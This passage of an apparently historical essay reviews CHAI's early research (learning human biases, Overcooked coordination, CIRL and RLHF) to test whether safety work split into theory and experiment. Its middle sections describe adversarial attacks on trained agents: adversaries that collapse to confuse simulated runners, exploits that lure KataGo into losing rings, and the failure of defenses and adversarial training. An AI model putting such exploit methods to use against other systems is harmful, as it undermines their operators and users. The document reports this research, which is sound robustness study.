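Suppose the resident of the house with two dirty rooms goes to the kitchen every day. She may want a clean kitchen and plan well. She may want a clean bedroom and always pick the wrong room. Or she may go to the kitchen out of habit and care about neither room. All three explanations predict that she will go there again tomorrow, so watching her for longer doesn't help distinguish them. In ordinary IRL, more varied choices would narrow down her values, but here no choice she makes can rule out the wrong explanations.

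Shah and colleagues therefore looked for the weakest assumptions that would make the problem solvable. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This excludes planners that behave arbitrarily from one situation to the next, but it can't distinguish someone who maximizes a reward function from someone who minimizes its negative, because the two behave identically. A robot that mistook the first for the second would do the worst thing possible. So they also assumed either that the robot knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

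To represent the planner, they used a *value iteration network*. This is a neural network that repeatedly applies the Bellman update, the basic step in solving an MDP, to every square on a grid. Because training can adjust the network's calculations, it can learn to plan badly in the same way as the person. When some rewards are known, the method has two steps:

1. Keep the known rewards fixed, and adjust the planner until it reproduces the person's behavior.
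2. Keep the planner fixed, and adjust the rewards in the remaining tasks until it reproduces the behavior there too.

When no rewards are known, the method first trains a network to plan, using 7,000 simulated tasks performed by an optimal agent. It then uses this planner to make a first guess at the person's rewards, and finally adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on grids of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. They simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones:

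- Two demonstrators gave too much weight to immediate rewards, like a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but takes the $100 when the day comes. The naive one didn't foresee the temptation, so it stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one. The sophisticated one took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it.
- An overconfident demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping into a penalty, and an underconfident one overestimated it.
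- A myopic demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead.

Each of the six also had a version that made random errors. The robot inferred the rewards from a demonstrator's behavior and then planned with them. The table gives the reward it earned as a share of the maximum, averaged over each set of six demonstrators and over all twelve:

| How the robot modeled the demonstrator | No random errors | Random errors | All |
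|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned with 7,000 known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned with no known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But when the demonstrators made no random errors, it did almost no better than assuming they were optimal, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggested that this was because a robot can do well in these grids just by finding the best square and staying there, and most of the biased demonstrators revealed where that square was.

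Replacing the network with an exact planner made a bigger difference, raising the result from 87% to 96%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the losses from planning with a neural network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning a bias. The table supports this only for demonstrators without random errors. When demonstrators made random errors, the exact planner did far worse than either version of learning, because it treated every mistake as deliberate. They didn't test an exact planner that allowed for some random errors, which would have been the fairest comparison.

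Another result illustrates the problem of separating biases from preferences. When the researchers left out the initial training on an optimal agent, the robot earned only about 3% of the maximum reward because the network had not learned what the demonstrator wanted. Yet on new grids with the walls moved, the same network predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training. Milli and Dragan found a similar gap between prediction and inference in their study of teaching.

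No people took part, and both versions needed 8,000 demonstrations of closely related tasks. People may also have different biases in different kinds of task, which would violate the first assumption. Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

Of the four papers, this one bears most directly on the center's theory because it tests whether data can replace the model of human behavior on which CIRL, inverse reward design and inference from the state of a room all depend. The impossibility proof means that data alone can't replace that model. *Human irrationality* (2021) adds that a bias can sometimes help the robot. In its example, a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so the robot learns nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the reward she likes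 better. A robot that knows she is an optimist can therefore learn more from her than from a rational person.

### Cooks that had only worked with themselves

Programs that learn Go or chess by playing against copies of themselves can beat people without having played against any. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that this works because the games are competitive. Suppose a program expects a perfect opponent and chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the program may get 7, so wrongly expecting perfect play does no harm. In a cooperative game, the program might choose a move that earns the team 8 points if its partner responds perfectly. If the partner makes a mistake, the team may get 1, the worst possible result.

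To test this, the researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens to cause different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in another neither cook can make a soup without the other's help. They trained separate agents for each kitchen, using several methods:

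- In self-play, an agent trained with a copy of itself.
- In population-based training, three agents trained with one another, and altered copies of the best ones replaced the worst.
- In human-aware training, an agent learned to work with a model of a person. The model was a network that imitated recordings of people playing together.
- The imitation model also played as an agent in its own right.

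The researchers had 12 to 17 usable recordings for each kitchen. They used half to build the model for human-aware training and the other half to build a separate model, the "proxy human", for testing.

The agents from self-play and population-based training scored very well with their usual partners, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even the agent that imitated people. The human-aware agent did much better and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the proxy. The paper shows the scores for each kitchen only in bar charts.

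Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that calculated nearly optimal plans instead of learning by trial and error. These agents showed the same drop when they planned for a perfect partner but were paired with the proxy human. Giving the planner an exact model of the proxy solved the problem, but the imperfect model from the training recordings didn't, because the planner relied on it too literally and the cooks got stuck repeating the same moves.

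In the human study, 60 people recruited on Mechanical Turk each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Teams with the human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens. In the other two, they scored about as well as teams with the better of the other agents. Overall, the human-aware agent did significantly better than the agents from self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). In some cases it did better with people than people did with each other.

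The result is weaker than these figures suggest. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games from the analysis, many because the participants spent their time watching the agent or getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). The researchers thought these participants were testing the agent's limits because they knew it was an AI. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of cooperation, but people may well treat a real assistant the same way.

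The researchers' observations help explain the scores. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot. People used both pots, so the agent stood waiting at the top one while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agent acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The human-aware agent could lead or follow. People also learned to work around an agent's habits, which the proxy human couldn't do. This may be why the differences were smaller in the human study than in simulation.

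Another explanation is that the human-aware agent benefited from an unpredictable partner, whether or not that partner resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since population-based training should also have prepared agents for variety and didn't help. But a population of three similar networks isn't very varied, and the researchers accepted that training in a much wider range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

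Later research with *Overcooked* explored this possibility. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. With one of the four, they scored significantly higher on average than people playing with an expert human partner (p = .045). *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure that variety alone doesn't prevent. An agent trained with a pool of different partners played with a person who disliked onions and wanted to make tomato soup, and it spoiled the soup by adding onions. The paper recommends training with partners that differ in their preferences as well as their habits, which brings *Overcooked* closer to an assistance game.

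The game has since become a common benchmark. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) helps the person adapt to the agent, the opposite of Carroll and colleagues' approach, by showing the agent's predicted moves as arrows on the screen. In a human study for *CooT* (2025), each participant played with seven agents in each of three kitchens. *BCR-DRL* (2024) calls the game a standardized benchmark and uses the imitation models that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Reusing these models makes results easier to compare, but each one imitates only a handful of recorded games and can't learn about its partner, so a high score with them is much weaker evidence than a high score with people.

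The 2019 results agree with the center's theory on one point, since the self-play agent failed with people for much the same reason as the mismatched players in Fisac and colleagues' example with the red and blue buttons. But Carroll and colleagues didn't present their work as a test of that theory, and they didn't cite the CIRL paper. Both cooks also knew that soup was worth 20 points, so the experiment tested whether an agent can coordinate with people. It left out the central problem of an assistance game, which is learning what a person wants.

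### Winning without standing up

An attacker can also make a trained agent fail. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same method works on game-playing agents that see images. But an attacker usually can't edit what a robot sees. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a self-driving car but can't make a building disappear from its camera image. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) whether an attacker could defeat an agent just by moving in its presence.

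Gleave and colleagues used four games between simulated robots. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other guards the goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The other two are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". The victims were agents that another group had trained through self-play for at least 680 million steps. They froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. Because the victim is frozen, its reactions are part of the environment, so the adversary faces an ordinary MDP.

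In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time, while the adversary stopped it 86% of the time. The adversary dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo, a player that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the adversary won 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than a normal opponent won.

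To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner, so that it always saw its opponent in a typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won:

| | Normal runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

The runner did worse against a normal blocker when it couldn't see its opponent, but it almost always beat the adversary that way, so the adversary must have been winning by affecting what the runner saw.

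Two other controls, an opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp, tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would have the same effect. They won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, so the adversary's particular movements mattered there. Unfamiliarity could explain part of the adversary's success in Kick and Defend, where the controls won between 30% and 50% of games.

The attack worked poorly on the ants. Gleave and colleagues suggested that agents are more vulnerable when they observe more about the opponent's body. The ants' joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, and the humanoids' take 24. This explanation fits the results, but an ant may also be less likely to fall over when confused because it has four legs.

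As a defense, the researchers trained the runner further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against normal blockers. Training against both kinds of opponent worked better, although normal blockers still won about 10 percentage points more often than before. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the defense may have given some protection against confusion.

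Gleave and colleagues' attack came out of research on the security of neural networks, and it involves neither a human nor an uncertain objective. Its one connection to the center's formal models is a theorem about free information that also appears in *The Off-Switch Game*. Gleave and colleagues cited the theorem and noted that their victims didn't behave like the ideal agents it describes, since they did better with less information. This is a reason to doubt that a robot controlled by a neural network would benefit from free information as those ideal agents do, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that the agent interprets what it learns correctly.

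### Superhuman programs with the same weakness

The simulated robots weren't very skilled, so better agents might be harder to fool. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Russell and three others from the 2019 team took part, along with researchers from MIT and the nonprofit FAR AI. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones, and KataGo plays far better than any person.

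Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game when the scoring rules favored the adversary. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually gave itself a more than 99% chance of winning until just before the capture. KataGo's strength depends partly on how many search steps it takes before each move, and more search made the attack less effective but didn't stop it:

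| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| 4,096 (already superhuman) | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million steps, KataGo would take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, so it was clearly exploiting a blind spot. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, which would let a human professional beat anyone. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two Go programs it had never played before.

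KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The old adversary soon stopped beating the updated program. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defense after KataGo had trained for longer, and tried two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, the type used in language models. New adversaries beat all of them:

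| Defense | Adversary's wins | Search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Training on more such positions, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The attack in the first row was new. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recovering. The other three were again variations on the ring. They looked much the same to people, but the programs apparently handled them differently.

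The defenses made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. However, a different adversary, from the last round, still won 42% at 65,536. Defending against any one attack also took little computation. The problem was finding enough attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues thought training on a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually work.

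The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. Carroll and colleagues' cooks had a related problem because they had never trained with a partner who used the other pot. Training language models on a fixed set of attacks has similar limits. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), the models can overfit to those attacks and stay vulnerable to opponents that adapt, and robustness remains "far from solved".

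## Whether the record undercuts the division between theory and experiment

By the end of 2019, CHAI had published both proofs about idealized players and attacks on trained networks. That alone doesn't refute the claim that early AI safety research split into two camps, since both camps could have worked at the same center. Testing the claim also requires knowing whether the same people did both kinds of work and whether the proofs and experiments influenced each other.

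### What people meant by the division

In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt wrote that committed supporters of the Engineering approach thought Philosophy was confused and ungrounded, while committed supporters of Philosophy thought most Engineering work was at best irrelevant to the long-term safety of machine learning. He started out closer to Engineering but came to believe that most machine learning researchers underrate Philosophy. In a discussion of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another essay in the series, he estimated that people in the field rely by default on 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy to make predictions, and recommended "more like 50/50". If one person can mix the two in any proportion, they are ways of thinking rather than separate camps.

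Steinhardt also noted that both sides expect trouble from misaligned objectives. Those on the Engineering side expect it because of systems like Facebook's recommendations, and those on the Philosophy side because of abstract arguments about superintelligence. Russell used both kinds of argument to reach the same conclusion, citing social media and King Midas.

A commenter on Steinhardt's first essay objected that people worried about extinction from AI weren't really doing engineering. The commenter said they used "a much more narrow ML research approach", which treats every safety problem as a potential machine learning problem. By that standard, most of CHAI's main papers share an approach, whether they contain a theorem or a user study.

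People who applied the division to organizations usually put MIRI and its mathematics on one side and the companies that trained large networks on the other. Those who compared safety groups at the time tended to describe CHAI as more applied than MIRI and closer to machine learning. Some critics later argued that mathematical safety research had made little progress because deep networks are hard to describe precisely.

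### Who wrote the proofs and who ran the experiments

The claim about people is the easiest to check. Dragan co-wrote seven of the center's nine main papers from 2016 to 2019, Russell co-wrote six, and every paper has at least one of them as an author.

The students didn't have separate supervisors for theory and experiment either. According to the interviewer Daniel Filan (2021), Dragan, Abbeel and Russell jointly advised Hadfield-Menell, who is best known for definitions and proofs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* includes Perry's introduction of Shah as a student of the same three. In *What's been happening in AI alignment*, Shah described his research as deep reinforcement learning in environments that involve humans. Shah and Hadfield-Menell also worked together on the method for asking a reward designer better questions.

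The table gives one example of each kind of work for six researchers:

| Researcher | Definition, model or proof | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell | *The Off-Switch Game* | People designing a reward function for each map |
| Dragan | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | People pushing a robot arm |
| Russell | The theorem about a robot with two owners | *Adversarial Policies* |
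| Milli | *Should Robots Be Obedient?* | Guessing goals from the moves of 60 people |
| Critch | Löb's theorem for limited programs | One small frozen lake, with no people |
| Halpern | Causal abstraction | None among the main papers |

The first four clearly did both theory and experiments, often in one paper, as when Milli and Dragan proved an ordering of robots and then checked it against human data. Critch and Halpern did almost only theory. Both had begun their lines of research elsewhere, Critch at MIRI and Halpern at Cornell, so the old division partly reappears inside the center. It lies between people who worked on learning from humans, where experiments are normal, and people who worked on logic and causation.

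Researchers outside CHAI also did both theory and experiments, though CHAI might still be an exception in the wider field. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong worked on the proof that behavior alone can't separate a person's biases from her preferences. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues there trained agents on Atari games while a human blocked catastrophic actions, and concluded that the method wouldn't scale. Carey, who had criticized the CIRL framework with a purely theoretical example, published a study in 2019 of agents that choose at random among their better options instead of always taking the best one. He proved new results about these agents and then tested them.

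Paul Christiano is the most striking case of a researcher who did both theory and experiment. He led the 2017 work at OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human comparisons, which was about as empirical as safety research got at the time. He also co-wrote, with Barasz and others, the 2014 paper about FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. He therefore helped start both a line of proofs that Critch continued and the training method later used for chatbots.

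MIRI fits the division better. In 2016, it announced that it would spend more time on machine learning, but most of what it published afterward was still mathematics. In late 2018, it decided to keep most new results private, so outsiders can't tell how its theory and experiments affected each other after that. The idea of a theoretical camp therefore describes MIRI reasonably well, but it poorly describes the wider group of researchers who wrote proofs.

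### Proofs that led to experiments

Theoretical and experimental papers can share authors without sharing ideas. A stronger test of a connection is whether a formal result gave someone a reason to run a particular experiment, or an experiment gave someone a reason to change a model.

The research on teaching combined theory and experiment. A 2016 theorem showed that an expert can be a poor teacher. Fisac and colleagues then modeled a person who teaches and a robot that expects to be taught, and Milli and Dragan checked the predictions against data from real people. The robot that expected teaching didn't show its predicted advantage.

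The theory made an otherwise unremarkable comparison between two programs with similar scores into evidence that people differ from the model in some way that matters. The result didn't end the debate, and in 2026 Fisac was still working on robots built on the assumption that people will be clear. He and Lazarski used one in their block-building example that year.

*Inverse Reward Design* also led to an experiment. Its formula treats a reward function as evidence about one environment, so a computer can combine reward functions that seem to conflict. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan built a method that does this and tested it with people. Without the formula, an engineer might still have thought of designing a separate reward function for each environment, but would have had no principled way to combine them.

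A proof by Armstrong and Mindermann, from outside the center, had ruled out learning both a person's goals and their mistakes from behavior alone. Shah and colleagues therefore knew that their experiment on human biases had to supply some further assumption.

Experiments also influenced theory, most clearly in the work on robot arms. Real users changed things they hadn't meant to change when they pushed the arm, so the researchers revised the robot's model of what a push means. Simulated people can't prompt this kind of correction, because they make only the mistakes their programmers thought of.

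### Results that stayed apart

In other cases, theory and experiment had little effect on each other. Critch's theorem about programs that read each other's code was obviously relevant to cooperation between machines. But the center's main papers from these years include no experiment with such programs, and it is hard to see how they could have. The theorem requires programs short enough to prove things about, while the center's experiments on cooperation used neural networks.

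The *Overcooked* study is a more surprising case, because Fisac and colleagues had already explained the main failure it found, using an example with red and blue buttons. Dragan co-wrote both papers and the original CIRL paper, but that didn't connect the two lines of work. Carroll and colleagues started from a contrast with competitive games and didn't cite CIRL.

*Adversarial Policies* found that victims did better with less information. This should have interested the theorists, since the argument of *The Off-Switch Game* depends on a robot that uses information well. But when Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game in 2024, they still studied the best possible pairs of strategies, with good reason, because they wanted to know whether deference fails even under ideal conditions. The center's early experiments didn't address the separate question of how badly interpreted information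 affects deference, and none of the main papers from 2016 to 2019 put a real person in front of a learning robot with an off switch.

Most of the links in these examples are within research on learning rewards, where Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and their students could move from an equation to a user study in about a year. Few connect that research with the rest of the center's work. The examples can't show how common such links were.

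The dates partly support Burden and colleagues' alternative account, in which safety research was mostly theoretical before 2014 and became more empirical afterward. CHAI's four papers on larger neural networks all came out in 2018 and 2019, after most of its best-known models. But the study of cars that influence human drivers dates from June 2016, the same month as the CIRL paper, so the center didn't begin with a purely theoretical period.

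### A reward function in every experiment

A defender of the division could accept all this and argue that the real disagreement was about whether to start from idealized agents or existing systems, rather than about proofs and measurements. Experiments, like proofs, can start from an idealized agent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a grid called Lavaland. They imagined, rather than observed, a robot driving into lava, then built a small world in which this would happen and checked that their method avoided it. This is close to a thought experiment, although a computer can produce results that thinking alone would probably miss. For instance, planning for the worst case at every step worked much better than doing so for a whole path. That result was new information about the algorithm, but not evidence about how often real designers make such mistakes.

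The robotics studies started from practical problems, such as an arm that returns to its planned path after someone pushes it away. But of the nine main papers, only *Adversarial Policies* tested agents that another group had trained. If the Engineering approach means starting with the failures of existing machine learning systems, CHAI did less of it than its number of experiments suggests.

The experiments with people also kept the theory's central assumption, that a person has a reward function. Ratner and colleagues gave participants a path to reproduce, while the people in Milli and Dragan's data and in the *Overcooked* experiments played for points. In each case the experimenters supplied the reward function, because they needed a known goal to measure how well a robot had inferred it or helped with it.

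Such studies can show that people pursue a goal badly or teach it unclearly, but not that someone has no stable goal or has several that can't be measured on one scale. The closest evidence of this comes from the uncooperative *Overcooked* games, whose players apparently wanted something other than the points. Carroll and colleagues had no use for these games in a study of cooperation, though they might have been the most interesting ones for a study of what people want from a machine.

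The most direct challenge to this framework from within the center was an argument rather than an experiment. Shah's 2018 essay series *Value Learning* examined the plan of giving an AI the correct utility function, meaning a score for every possible outcome. Because this is so difficult, he went back to the arguments for using utility functions at all. That December, Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (2018) sorted the field's methods within the framework of expected utility maximization, in which an agent chooses whatever has the highest average score. Carroll's use of the framework for a survey doesn't mean he thought it was the right description of people or machines. Still, he had organized the field around utility functions after Shah had questioned them, and the two wrote the *Overcooked* paper together in 2019.

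Researchers disagreed about idealized agents, but their disagreement doesn't match the division between theory and experiment. Ratner and colleagues assumed a reward function in their work with real participants, while Shah's essays, which involved no participants, questioned whether to rely on a reward function at all. Carey's example of a programming error was pure theory, but it was about what happens when a system differs from the ideal one its designer intended.

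### The center and training from human feedback

If the center's models had shaped how companies train language models, that would be the strongest evidence that theory and practice were connected. The main candidate for such influence is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In June 2017, Christiano and five co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the form of it now used with deep networks, and none of the six worked at CHAI.

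Their method repeats three steps:

1. An agent acts in a simulation or a game, and a person sees pairs of clips a second or two long and picks the better one in each pair.
2. A neural network learns a reward function r that predicts these choices.
3. The agent learns by ordinary deep reinforcement learning to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible.

OpenAI later applied the same idea to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

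P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards for each clip. If A scores one point more than B, the network predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time.

This model is the Boltzmann-rational human with two options. *The Off-Switch Game* uses the same curve for the probability that a person lets the robot act, with the action's value in place of the difference between the clips. But the resemblance isn't evidence that either group borrowed from the other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, and Christiano and colleagues cited them for it. About a month after the RLHF paper went online, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues presented their own method for learning from comparisons, so their study is an unlikely source for that paper too.

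There is one documented connection between the theory and the experiments. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could be seen as an instance of CIRL in which the human can act only by stating preferences. But they traced their basic approach to earlier work on learning from preferences by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and their algorithm doesn't use CIRL's theorems about teaching or about reducing the game to a single decision-maker.

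A method's fit with the CIRL framework is weak evidence that CIRL influenced it, because so many methods fit. Carroll concluded that all the approaches in his survey could be written as instances of CIRL. The definition allows any set of actions for the human, so a person who demonstrates a task, corrects a robot or chooses between two clips is playing some version of the game. This makes CIRL useful for comparing methods, but not for establishing where they came from.

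RLHF also leaves out the feature that Russell cared about most. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and used the disagreement between them to decide which clips to show people, much as the center's researchers chose informative questions. When acting, though, the agent maximized the average of the networks' predictions, which makes it a standard-model machine with an objective learned from people's choices. Suppose three networks score an action at 8, 8 and −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. The average is 2, so the agent acts. A robot in an assistance game that considered the three scores equally likely, and could ask a rational person without penalty, would expect (8 + 8 + 0) / 3, or about 5.3, from asking first.

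In 2018, DeepMind researchers, some of whom had worked on the RLHF paper, considered the center's approach more closely in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They objected that the human in a CIRL game might simply transmit the reward function, and they chose to develop reward modeling instead. Researchers at a leading company therefore discussed the center's theory, but in this case they did not adopt it.

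### People and problems that carried over

The center may have had more influence through its people than through its mathematical work. Filan (2020) reported that Shah was about to become a research scientist at DeepMind. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) said she had been responsible for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind for almost a year, including the safety of current models such as Gemini and plans for more advanced ones.

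The title of Dragan's talk names a problem that she and her students had studied since 2017: what happens when a machine has the wrong model of a person. It is reasonable to think that this experience affects how she approaches language models. But neither she nor Shah could have influenced the invention of RLHF from inside DeepMind, because both arrived years later. Their job titles are also not evidence that a particular model uses a particular idea.

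Former and current members of the center also helped explain where RLHF goes wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Sadigh and Carroll co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) with Stephen Casper and others. *Open Problems* separates problems that better methods might solve from those that would require changing RLHF's basic approach. The second group includes the difficulty of representing one person's values with a reward function and the impossibility of representing a diverse society with a single one.

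These objections also apply to CIRL, which assumes one human with one fixed reward function. Several of the people who had developed the theory were now listing that central assumption among the fundamental problems of another method that shares it. This is some of the best evidence that the researchers didn't confine themselves to theory, though the criticism is mostly an argument and a review of other studies rather than a new measurement.

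Recent work on assistance games combines theory and experiment more openly. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, describes the aims as formalizing how assistants learn preferences under uncertainty and building environments that better encourage this learning. It names both Russell and Dragan, and lists AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, among the results.

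Another listed result, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, does use language models, and Dragan is a co-author. The assistant's goal is to increase a person's ability to bring about changes she might want, so it doesn't first have to infer her reward function. If she is writing a program, for example, the assistant might complete the routine parts and leave the next real decision to her. This approach keeps the center's original aim of helping people get what they want but drops the inference step, which was the subject of most of its early researchers' theorems and experiments.
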